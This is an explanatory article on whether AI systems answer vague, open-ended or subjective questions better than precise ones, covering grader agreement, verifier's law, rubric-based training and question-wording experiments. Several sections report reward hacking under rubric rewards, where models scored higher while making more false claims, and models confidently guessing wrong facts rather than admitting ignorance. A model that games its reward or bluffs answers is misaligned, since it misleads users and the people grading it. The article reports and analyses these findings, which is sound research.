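# Do AI systems answer vague and subjective questions better than precise ones? The evidence and how it is measured

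## What the claim says and what "better" could mean

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people who use them get the impression that they do best on loose questions that ask for an opinion or an explanation, such as whether to change careers, and make mistakes on questions with one exact answer, such as the date of a treaty. A number of researchers hold the opposite view, that AI does best on questions whose answers someone can check and worst on the rest.

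Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, argued for the popular impression in *Are better models better?* at the start of 2025. He wrote that some questions have no wrong answers, only better and worse ones, while for others an answer is either right or useless. His example was the number of elevator operators in the United States in 1980, which the census put at 21,982. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave a wrong number, gave a different wrong number when Evans pointed it to the census, and still failed when he supplied the document and explained where to look. The example fairly illustrates what people have in mind, though one lookup cannot show how models compare across kinds of question, and models have improved a great deal since then.

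Part of the disagreement is about words. "Vague", "subjective" and "open-ended" describe different things, and so do the several meanings of "better".

### One subject, four questions

The Peace of Westphalia is the name for two treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in the Holy Roman Empire. Someone might ask a chatbot any of these about it:

- In what year did the parties sign it?
- Roughly when did they sign it?
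- Why did the war before it last so long?
- Was it a good settlement?

A question that asks for the year is precise, meaning that it has one correct answer, or a small set of them, that someone can check. The parties signed in October 1648, so "1648" is right and "1647" is wrong. Researchers call the known correct answer the answer key, or the ground truth.

A question that asks roughly when something happened is vague because it leaves open how exact the answer must be. "1648", "the 1640s" and "the middle of the seventeenth century" would all do. These answers differ in grain, or exactness. A year is finer than a decade, and a decade is finer than a century. A question is also vague if it leaves open which of several things the asker means. "When did they sign the peace at Münster?" could refer to the treaty between the emperor and France, signed in October 1648, or the one between Spain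 and the Dutch Republic, signed in January of that year.

These two sorts of vagueness have opposite effects. Asking for a less specific answer makes a question easier, because more answers count as correct, while leaving out a detail makes it harder. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi and colleagues (2026) left out details on purpose. They shortened a quiz question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of to "Of which tribe was this chief?" and kept the same answer key. Nobody could reliably answer the short version. So an experiment on vague questions can come out for or against AI depending on what the experimenter removed.

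The question of why the Thirty Years' War lasted so long is open-ended, because many answers could satisfy it. The historian Peter Wilson (2018), in *The 30 Years’ War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague*, answers it with a chain of causes. The Habsburg emperors treated their opponents as rebels and confiscated their lands, which left many exiles with nothing to lose by fighting on. Foreign powers then backed the exiles for their own reasons. The Dutch, for instance, wanted to keep Austria too busy to help Spain. Near the end, each side's diplomats kept asking for one more victory to improve their bargaining position. Another historian could weigh these causes differently without being wrong, but parts of any such answer can still be checked. The Bohemians lost the Battle of White Mountain in 1620, so an essay that dates it to 1630 contains an error even if its argument is good.

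Whether the Peace of Westphalia was a good settlement is a subjective question, since the best answer depends on the values, tastes or situation of the person who asks or judges. A Calvinist prince and a Bohemian exile could have agreed on every fact and still reached opposite verdicts, because Calvinists gained legal recognition while the exiles did not get their old position back. Pope Innocent X declared the peace null and void. Wilson notes that nineteenth-century historians, many of them Protestants, saw a Protestant victory, though the Austrian Habsburgs came out stronger.

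A question can have several of these properties at once, or only one. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o label 3,580 questions from five collections that researchers use to test chatbots, allowing more than one label per question. About 76 percent were open-ended and 27 percent closed-ended, meaning that they called for a specific, concise answer. Only about 19 percent were subjective, and 18 percent left out something essential. "What is the best team in the league?" got two labels because it asks for an opinion and doesn't name the league. A request to summarize recent work on mRNA is open-ended but not very subjective. A result about open-ended questions is therefore mostly not a result about subjective ones, although writers often conflate the two. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, group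 all of these as "ill-defined" tasks, which have no fixed objective standard for success. That category is reasonable for designing tests but too broad for asking which kind of question AI handles better.

### Vague questions and non-committal answers

A reply can also be vague. A non-committal answer lists possibilities or hedges without saying which is right, and it can follow any kind of question, including a precise one. Evans reports that Claude, when asked the precise elevator question, declines to answer and says it would probably make the figure up.

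A model can also give a committed answer to a vague question. In *Stop Asking AI for Answers*, Marek Kowal describes pasting the same draft article and the same checklist into two separate chats with one model. One reply advised against publishing yet, and the other recommended publishing at once. Kowal thinks the model silently settled on a different meaning in each chat for items such as whether the draft had dry humour, then applied that meaning with full confidence. This is one anecdote, and ordinary randomness in the model's output might explain the difference just as well, but both replies were committed either way.

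The distinction matters for scoring. If a model answers the year question with "the seventeenth century", the answer is true but doesn't give the asker the year. Whoever marks it decides whether it counts as right, wrong or half right, so a model that often hedges can look accurate under one marking rule and useless under another.

### Three meanings of "better"

The claim that AI answers vague and subjective questions better than precise ones could mean that graders, the people or models that score the answers, give higher marks to its answers to vague questions. It could also mean that those answers contain fewer errors, or that AI comes closer to human experts, or further ahead of them, on vague questions than on precise ones.

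The figures below are invented. They describe one model and a group of human experts who answered the same 100 precise and 100 open-ended questions.

| | Precise questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the model's answers, out of 10 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Model answers with at least one error, out of 100 | 8 | 31 |
| Average rating of the experts' answers, out of 10 | 6.2 | 9.3 |

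The model does better on open-ended questions than on precise ones when measured by ratings (8.6 against 7.1), but worse when measured by errors, since nearly a third of its open-ended answers contain something false. The high ratings mean that graders either forgave these mistakes or overlooked them. A masked error is a mistake that a grader misses because the answer reads well. The model also does worse relative to the experts, going from 0.9 points ahead on precise questions to 0.7 behind on open-ended ones, because the experts' ratings rose more than the model's.

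The error rate also depends on whether we count answers or statements. Suppose each open-ended answer makes 20 factual statements and each faulty answer contains just one false one. Then 31 of 2,000 statements are false, or about 1.6 percent, while the precise answers, at one statement each, are wrong 8 percent of the time. Counted by statement, the model is more accurate on the open-ended questions. Neither count is correct in general. The share of faulty answers matters to someone who will act on a whole essay, and the share of false statements matters to someone who wants to know how reliable the model's individual assertions are. For subjective questions, both counts cover only the facts offered in support of a verdict, because a verdict such as "it was a good settlement" can't be an error.

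A clear advantage of comparing AI systems with experts is that both answer the same questions, so if the open-ended set happens to be easy, both score higher. The weakness is that the result depends on who the experts were, how long they had, and whether they could look things up.

### The opposing position

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They are discussing recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI automating AI research. They write that most tests of progress towards it use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI has advanced rapidly on those tasks. In their own first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

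*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an earlier essay in the same newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, makes clearer what they mean by open-ended. In such research, it often takes some time to tell whether an approach has worked, and the researcher has to test ideas, abandon some and go back. The writers call their findings tentative and acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. They also expect quick progress to continue wherever success can be verified, and give the efficiency of AI systems as an example.

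That case shows a difference in vocabulary. The request to speed up a program is open-ended in the sense defined above, because many changes could make it faster, but we can time the program to check whether a change worked. The chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe is between what people can readily check and what they can't, which is not quite the same as the distinction between precise questions and other questions. Their evidence also concerns projects that last for days, which are much larger than a question typed into a chat window.

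Their claim is mainly about how the agents compare with experts, since the agents fell short of a standard set by human researchers. The popular impression is mainly about how people rate answers, and partly about errors. Both could be true of the same model, which could give advice that people like and get an occasional census figure wrong, yet do worse than specialists on long tasks that have no answer key. They conflict only if they refer to the same kind of question and use the same meaning of "better". The chasm is worth taking seriously even before looking at the evidence, because developers can automatically reward a model for right answers only where a program can recognize them. Elsewhere, they rely more on predictions of what people will approve of.

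### Graders and how far they agree

With an answer key, grading can be close to mechanical. Without one, graders often work from a rubric, a written list of points for which an answer gains or loses marks. A rubric for the question about the length of the war might give one mark for mentioning the confiscations and another for foreign support of the exiles, and take one off for each wrong date. The grader may be a person or a language model, called a model judge. Zhou and Shbita recommend using a program to check whatever a program can decide, such as whether a diagram's code is valid, and saving the model judge for narrow questions about the rest. But mechanical checks can give marks to useless answers. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions about format, a dummy that replied "AAA" to everything scored 17.55, while GPT-2, a real but very old model, scored 19.72.

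Researchers usually check a grader by having a second grader mark the same answers and reporting the agreement rate, the share of answers on which both gave the same verdict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about statutes, compared a model judge with human raters on answers by GPT-4o. The numbers are percentages of all the answers.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
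|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The agreement rate is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3 percent. That sounds high, but two graders who mostly say "correct" will often agree even if neither reads the answers. Kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

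Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that the top of the fraction is how much the graders' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is how much perfect agreement would have exceeded it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

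In the statute study, the judge marked 62.1 percent of the answers correct and the humans marked 72.0 percent correct. By chance, both would mark 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447 of the answers correct and 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106 incorrect, so Pe is 0.553. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.

In that table, the judge failed 10.8 percent of answers that humans had passed, and passed only 0.9 percent that humans had failed. One cause, according to *Beyond Case Law*, is that the judge may mark down an answer that fits the facts but is underspecified, where a person would accept it. An answer that is too general can therefore be marked right or wrong depending on who marks it, even when both have the answer key.

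Judges with similar agreement rates can have very different kappas. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all of them. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement rate of 84.9 percent but a kappa of only 0.51. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 69 percent of the items. On agreement rate alone, this judge would seem nearly as good as the one in the statute study.

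A kappa of 1 is not a realistic target either, since people disagree with each other too. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which had graders look for violations of a rubric in chatbot replies, found a kappa of 0.71 between its model judge and its human graders, and 0.76 between one human and another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured 0.80 between human graders who had a reference answer to mark against. One would expect higher agreement with a reference answer, but the tasks were different, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.80 is a hint at most. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often share no single ground truth on matters such as humour.

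Graders disagree about answers to vague questions partly because they imagine different people asking, and so interpret the question differently. When Malaviya and colleagues gave graders made-up details about the asker (for example, that the person wondering whether coffee is healthy has high blood pressure), agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among model judges and 3 to 5 among people.

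Even a very high kappa only means that graders give the same verdicts, which can still be mistaken. For example, two graders who both pass the essay that wrongly puts White Mountain in 1630 are in perfect agreement about it.

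## What theory predicts: fewer ways to be wrong, but less training where answers cannot be checked

There are two opposing theoretical arguments about whether AI should do better on vague questions. The argument for is that a vague question has more acceptable answers, so there are fewer ways to get it wrong. The argument against is that developers can train a model most effectively when a program can check its answers, which is mostly possible for precise questions.

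### Being exact and being right

When someone is unsure of an answer, a coarse estimate is more likely to be true than a precise one, but it tells the reader less. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

Suppose a model estimates the year of a treaty. Its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, so about two thirds of the probability lies within 10 years of its best guess. The person asking knows only that the treaty falls within a range of 1,000 years. We can measure the information in an answer in bits, where each bit halves the range of possible years, so an answer that narrows the range to g years carries log₂(1000/g) bits.

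| Answer | Chance that it is true | Information if true | Chance × information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact year | 4% | 10.0 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Within 5 years either way | 38% | 6.6 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Within 25 years either way | 99% | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |

Moving from the exact year to the 50-year span makes the answer about 25 times as likely to be true, but removes a little over half of the information. The last column shows the average information the asker gets if a false answer counts as zero bits. By that measure, the best answer would be a span of about 18 years either way, which is true 93 percent of the time and gives an average of 4.5 bits. Other scoring rules would give other spans, since a false date can do more harm than no date.

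A less precise question helps this much only because the model's estimate is so uncertain. If the standard deviation were 1 year, the model would give the exact year 38 percent of the time, and a range of 5 years either way would almost certainly include it. A model that can reliably give the exact date does no better on a looser question. So the advantage should shrink as models learn more, and it should be largest for obscure facts that a model has only partly learned.

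The calculation also assumes that a model answers every question from one consistent set of beliefs, which may be false. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) gave a Qwen model two-step questions, and then only the second step with the first answer filled in, which is easier by construction. They measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. On 31 percent of the questions, confidence was lower on the easier version. A question about the decade is also logically easier than one about the year, but a model won't necessarily do better on it. Experiments on multi-grain question answering, which accept answers at several levels of exactness, test this directly.

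### How people choose a grain

People make the same trade-off. In Yaniv and Foster (1997), *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions and chose how fine a scale to use for each. If they had always put their best guess on the finest scale, they would have been right 5 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent on the second-coarsest. (The coarsest covered the whole range, so it could not be wrong.) But the answers they actually gave were right between 37 and 56 percent of the time on every scale except the coarsest, and the coarser answers were no more reliable than the fine ones. This was because the students had used coarse scales for the questions they knew least about. Comparing a model's coarse answers with its exact ones can hide the benefit of coarseness in the same way, so a fair test holds the fact constant and changes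 only the level of precision.

Morris Goldsmith, Asher Koriat and a colleague studied how people choose between precise and vague answers in 2002. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) describes the results. Participants answered each question at two levels of precision, such as a 3-year and a 10-year interval for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title, and then picked which answer to submit. They picked the more precise one about 55 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the choices fit a simple rule, which was to give the more precise answer if confidence in it passed some minimum. When the experimenters paid more for precision, participants lowered the minimum.

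Ackerman and Goldsmith added a second rule, that an answer must be informative enough to be worth giving. Someone with no idea when Disney released *Snow White* could safely say "sometime between 1880 and 1970", but would sound ridiculous. People who know too little to satisfy both rules often give an answer they don't much believe, unless they are allowed to say "don't know".

This explains why a vague question is easier to answer well from partial knowledge. If a question asks for the year, someone who is unsure has to guess, admit ignorance or sound evasive. "Roughly when?" lets the same person give an answer that is both true and acceptable. Human experts benefit in the same way, so the argument is about how often answers are wrong and gives no reason to expect AI to do better relative to experts.

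It also doesn't apply easily to open-ended questions. A writer can avoid some errors by leaving doubtful details out of an essay, but an essay contains many statements, and any of them could be wrong.

### General statements and high ratings

Readers dislike coarse estimates when they can see that they are coarse. In one of their 1995 studies, Yaniv and Foster showed people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them that the true number was 159. Ninety percent thought the first estimate was better, although only the second contained the true number. Yaniv and Foster explain such preferences as a trade-off between the error relative to the estimate's width and the width itself. The first estimate's midpoint is off by 14, or 1.4 times its width, but readers accepted that error because the second gave them almost no information.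 Yaniv and Foster also point out that readers reward an informative estimate when they hear it, but reward accuracy later, when the truth is known.

Coarseness has a different effect when the reader can't see it, as the psychologist Bertram Forer showed with his own students. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes how 39 members of an introductory psychology class filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Most of the statements came from a newsstand astrology book.

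Before learning of the trick, the students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The mean was 4.26, and only five of the 39 gave less than 4. They marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. *The Barnum Effect*, a set of university lecture notes on what is also called the Forer effect, gives an average of 4.2 for repeats of the experiment in the 1970s and 1980s.

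The sketch is an extreme case of the trade-off. Most of it was true, but it fitted everyone about equally well, so it gave almost no information about any one student. Unlike the people who judged the United Nations estimates, the students had no second sketch to help them see how uninformative the first was. Chatbot users are usually in the same position. Advice to weigh security against growth before changing careers fits nearly everybody, but a user who sees only one reply may take it as insight into their own case.

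Forer's experiment shows that a sketch with almost no content can get a high overall rating. It does not show that vague descriptions get higher ratings than specific ones, because he had no comparison group that received accurate, specific sketches. The students also believed that a psychologist had written the sketches for them personally. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more likely to mislead than ratings of each statement separately, and his data support this. Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect score, but only two of the 39 then marked all 13 statements as true.

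### Two ways to reward an answer

The opposing argument starts from how developers train models. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Methods differ mainly in where the score comes from.

Training on checkable rewards uses an answer key or a test that a program can run:

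1. The developer collects questions with known answers, such as competition mathematics.
2. The model writes one or more answers to each question.
3. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored 1 and lowers that of the rest.
5. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

Training on human approval needs an extra stage at the start, because nobody has a key for "Should I change careers?" People first compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. The main model then writes answers to open-ended requests, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and the algorithm makes the high scorers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty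 when the model drifts too far from its starting point. What they maximize is then

average of r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where r(x, y) is the predicted approval of answer y to request x, and β sets how heavily drift counts.

A reward model learns whatever its raters liked, including their mistakes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, which means a plausible invention gets a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. This training can even make wrong answers more convincing. When a program checks the answers instead, style doesn't affect the score, but a correct answer gets full marks even if the model reached it by bad reasoning.

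### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this difference into a general claim. Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A sudoku puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check, whereas checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter on tasks that are easy to verify.

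Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made much the same claim in November 2025, calling verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well. Developers have acted on the idea. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that checkable rewards dominate recent training, and that developers who once checked answers to simple questions now build complex environments in which a model carries out whole tasks.

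As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei also observes, a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. Few well-known tests could therefore have shown AI doing well at something hard to check. "Proportional" is also a figure of speech here, since nobody has measured verifiability on a scale and tested the relationship.

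An experiment by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, complicates the theory's predictions. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts for each. One copy trained on mathematics problems with an answer key. Another trained on chat requests with a reward model and no answer key. The figures are average scores in percent.

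| | Mathematics and science | Code | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39 | 51 | 15 |
| Checkable rewards on mathematics | 45 | 72 | 47 |
| Human approval on chat | 46 | 69 | 70 |

Training a model on approval improved its mathematics about as much as training it on mathematics with an answer key did, but the copy trained with the answer key remained far worse at conversation. On this evidence, a model can get better at precise questions without anyone checking its answers to them. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness.

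The result is less damaging to verifier's law than it first appears. The training runs lasted about three hours and used small models. Such runs mostly bring out abilities that the original model already had, while the law concerns how far training can go. On the AIME, the hardest of the mathematics contests, checkable rewards kept a small lead (14.3 against 11.7 percent). The conversation scores record which answers a model judge preferred, so they reveal little about errors. With a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the approval-trained copy still won, but by 8 to 13 points instead of 15 to 31.

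### Rubrics as rewards

If checkability is the bottleneck, an obvious remedy is to make open-ended answers more checkable. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science. A strong language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then wrote 16 answers per question, and a model judge scored them against the rubric. In the simplest version, the judge decides whether the answer satisfies each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items satisfied:

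reward = (sum of the weights of satisfied items) / (sum of all weights)

With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, a short rubric for an essay on why the Thirty Years' War lasted so long might have two essential items worth 1.0 each (the confiscations and the foreign support for the exiles), one important item worth 0.7 (each side's hope for a better bargaining position) and one pitfall worth 0.9 (avoiding wrong dates). An essay that covers both essential items, leaves out the bargaining and misdates a battle scores 2.0 / 3.6, or 0.56. If the judge overlooks the wrong date, the essay scores 2.9 / 3.6, or 0.81, and training on that inflated score makes essays like it more likely.

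In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. Compared with training on a judge's unaided score, this produced relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but stronger evidence of improvement, because that test has an answer key, while HealthBench rewards satisfying rubrics, which the model had practised.

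Later work found similar transfer to questions with answer keys. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), rubric training raised a model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 8 points, though it started at 24 percent, about the level of random guessing among four options. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score rose from 33.5 to 38.8 percent.

Training can also transfer to new open-ended tasks. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports an average gain of 6.3 points on three benchmarks outside its training data. On the legal benchmark among them, advisory and free-writing tasks gained 10.7 and 12.6 points, while case analysis that depended on knowledge gained only 3.2. Training on mathematics with checkable rewards brought no improvement on the three benchmarks. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, saw a jump from 15 to 47 percent in conversation, but their model had no previous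 training in answering requests and could gain from almost any training, whereas the *QUBRIC* baseline had already learned from example answers.

But a higher rubric score does not guarantee a better answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with a fairly reliable judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the original model. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they were not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

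The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while under 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. Their judges without rubrics were also models.

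The damage varies by field. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two model judges who saw no rubric both preferred the untrained model in clinical consultation and the trained one in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed about science. This fits the idea that rubric training is safest where quality is mostly a matter of taste and riskiest where an answer can sound complete and be wrong. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found a similar conflict in long factual answers between strict rewards for accuracy and rewards for covering a rubric, though a mixture of the two improved both accuracy and coverage over the starting model.

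### Why models guess at exact answers

Checkable rewards also encourage models to guess on the questions those rewards are supposed to improve. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. If a student's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never does worse on average, however small p is. A model with a 4 percent chance of naming the right date therefore maximizes its expected score by naming one, since a vaguer answer such as "sometime in autumn" earns nothing when the answer key is an exact date.

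Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric, but it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds t. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing the year with a 4 percent chance of being right would lose 8.6 points on average.

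Kalai and colleagues also explain why models guess wrong on some precise questions. A model can learn spelling or arithmetic from patterns, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training on text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Evans's question about elevator operators depends on the same kind of fact. Search helps when it finds the fact, but when it doesn't, the incentive to guess returns.

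Precise questions have checkable answers, but training on those answers helps with some kinds of question more than others. A model can work out the answer to a competition problem, and training on such problems makes it better at solving new ones. An obscure date is something it either remembers or doesn't, so training on such questions mainly teaches it to commit to a guess. The popular impression that AI gets exact questions wrong probably comes more from obscure facts, and researchers' opposite impression more from mathematics and code.

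### The predictions

The two arguments are compatible, because they concern different meanings of "better". Appearance should favour vague questions and competence should favour precise ones.

Theory predicts that people will rate answers to vague and subjective questions more highly than the content warrants, because general statements are hard to fault and training on approval selects for whatever readers like. The gap should narrow when graders mark statements one at a time, since Forer's students were less gullible when they judged statements individually than when they judged them as a whole.

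AI systems should give fewer wrong answers about the same fact when the question accepts a less specific answer, especially if the fact is obscure. A question that leaves out a detail they need should lead to more wrong answers. Open-ended questions that call for long answers could produce more or fewer errors, depending on whether one counts faulty answers or false statements.

Compared with human experts, AI should do best on tasks where a program can check the answer and worst where only slow expert judgement can. This is the least secure of the predictions because it depends on developers continuing to find open-ended work hard to reward. If training with rubrics or reward models improved AI's open-ended work as reliably as training with answer keys has improved its mathematics, how AI compares with experts would no longer depend on whether a program can check the answer.

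## Experiments that change only the wording of the question

The best way to test the predictions about errors is to keep the subject fixed and change only how much information the question contains or how exact the answer has to be. Some researchers have accepted less precise answers about a known fact, and others have left out information about a specific target. The two approaches gave opposite results.

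### Accepting coarser answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, tested whether models know more than exact marking shows. Their results are now dated because they used PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. They took 12,452 factual questions, such as where a person was born or who wrote a book, each with one exact answer. They then had a language model add coarser correct answers, using short descriptions from the database Wikidata. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, the accepted answers became, from fine to coarse, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. Yona and colleagues checked 124 questions by hand and found every answer correct, though about 6 percent of the cases included an answer so general that anyone could have worked it out from the question.

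Each reply gets two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the reply matches any answer in the key, and 0 otherwise. Informativeness depends on how fine the matching answer is:

informativeness = exp(−λ × (i − 1))

Here i is the answer's place in the list, and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. With λ = 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" earns 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37. A wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing.

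Accepting coarser answers made little difference by itself. For the larger PaLM 2 model, 49.5 percent of ordinary answers matched the exact answer, another 5.6 percent matched only a coarser one, and 44.9 percent matched neither. The gain was small because the models kept giving exact answers even when they were unsure. ChatGPT did the same when Yona and colleagues asked it for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils. It gave three different dates in 1958, which was the correct year, but all three days were wrong.

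Yona and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and had a language model state what the answers had in common, which turns the three dates into "1958". Accuracy on these combined answers was nearly 20 points higher with the multi-grain key than with the exact key. The gap was also large when they told the model to match its level of detail to its confidence.

The 20-point figure overstates the benefit, because exact marking counts every coarse answer as wrong, even when the model could have given the exact one. A fairer comparison is with the same model's ordinary answers. For the medium-sized PaLM 2, combining answers cut the share of wrong replies from 50 percent to about 36 percent. Coarse correct answers rose from 5 to 20 percent, and "I don't know" made up another 7 percent. By subtraction, exact correct answers fell from about 45 to 37 percent, so the model also gave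 up some precision that it could have delivered.

The benefit was largest for obscure facts, as the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness predicts. Exact accuracy fell steeply for people and places whose Wikipedia pages had few readers, while multi-grain accuracy levelled off. Some of the benefit may come from guessing, since a Russian-sounding name suggests Russia as a birthplace but doesn't suggest a city. The experiment changed the marking and the way the model answered, but not the questions. Yona and colleagues suggest changing the questions in future work, for example by asking "In what year was Mark Bils born?"

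### Leaving out which thing is meant

Vagueness about the target has the opposite effect. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024), in *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches that annotators had found ambiguous. Someone who asks for the home stadium of the Cardinals, for instance, could mean the Arizona football team or the St. Louis baseball team. People had already written clearer versions of each question. Keluskar and colleagues gave both versions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and compared the replies with the answer key.

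Clearer questions raised GPT-4o's score from 0.759 to 0.858 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.692 to 0.783. The scores measure how similar in meaning the replies are to the answer key, according to another model, with 1 for identical texts. They are not percentages of correct answers, and a wrong stadium may still count as fairly similar to the right one, so the result shows the direction of the effect better than its size. A low score also doesn't always indicate a mistake, since naming the baseball stadium is a reasonable answer to a question that could be about either sport, even if the key gives the football stadium.

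The models could close only part of the gap by themselves. When GPT-4o added background to the ambiguous question before answering it, its score rose to 0.789. The background helped when it fitted the intended meaning, but sometimes the model supplied the wrong background and its answer moved further from the answer key.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In conversation, people often start with a rough request and fill in the details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by cutting complete instructions into pieces. One was a school mathematics problem, which they divided like this:

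1. How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
2. He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs per hour.
4. He's trying to get to 60 total.
5. The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers after the fourth piece will answer three hours, then have to replace that answer when the fifth piece arrives.

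Laban and colleagues split up 600 instructions for six tasks: writing Python code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores averaged 39 percent lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. As a control, the models also received all the pieces together in a bulleted list, and scored 95.1 percent as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording itself did little harm. The scoring even favoured the piecemeal condition, because a model got credit for its best attempt in the conversation but had only one attempt at the complete instruction, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper.

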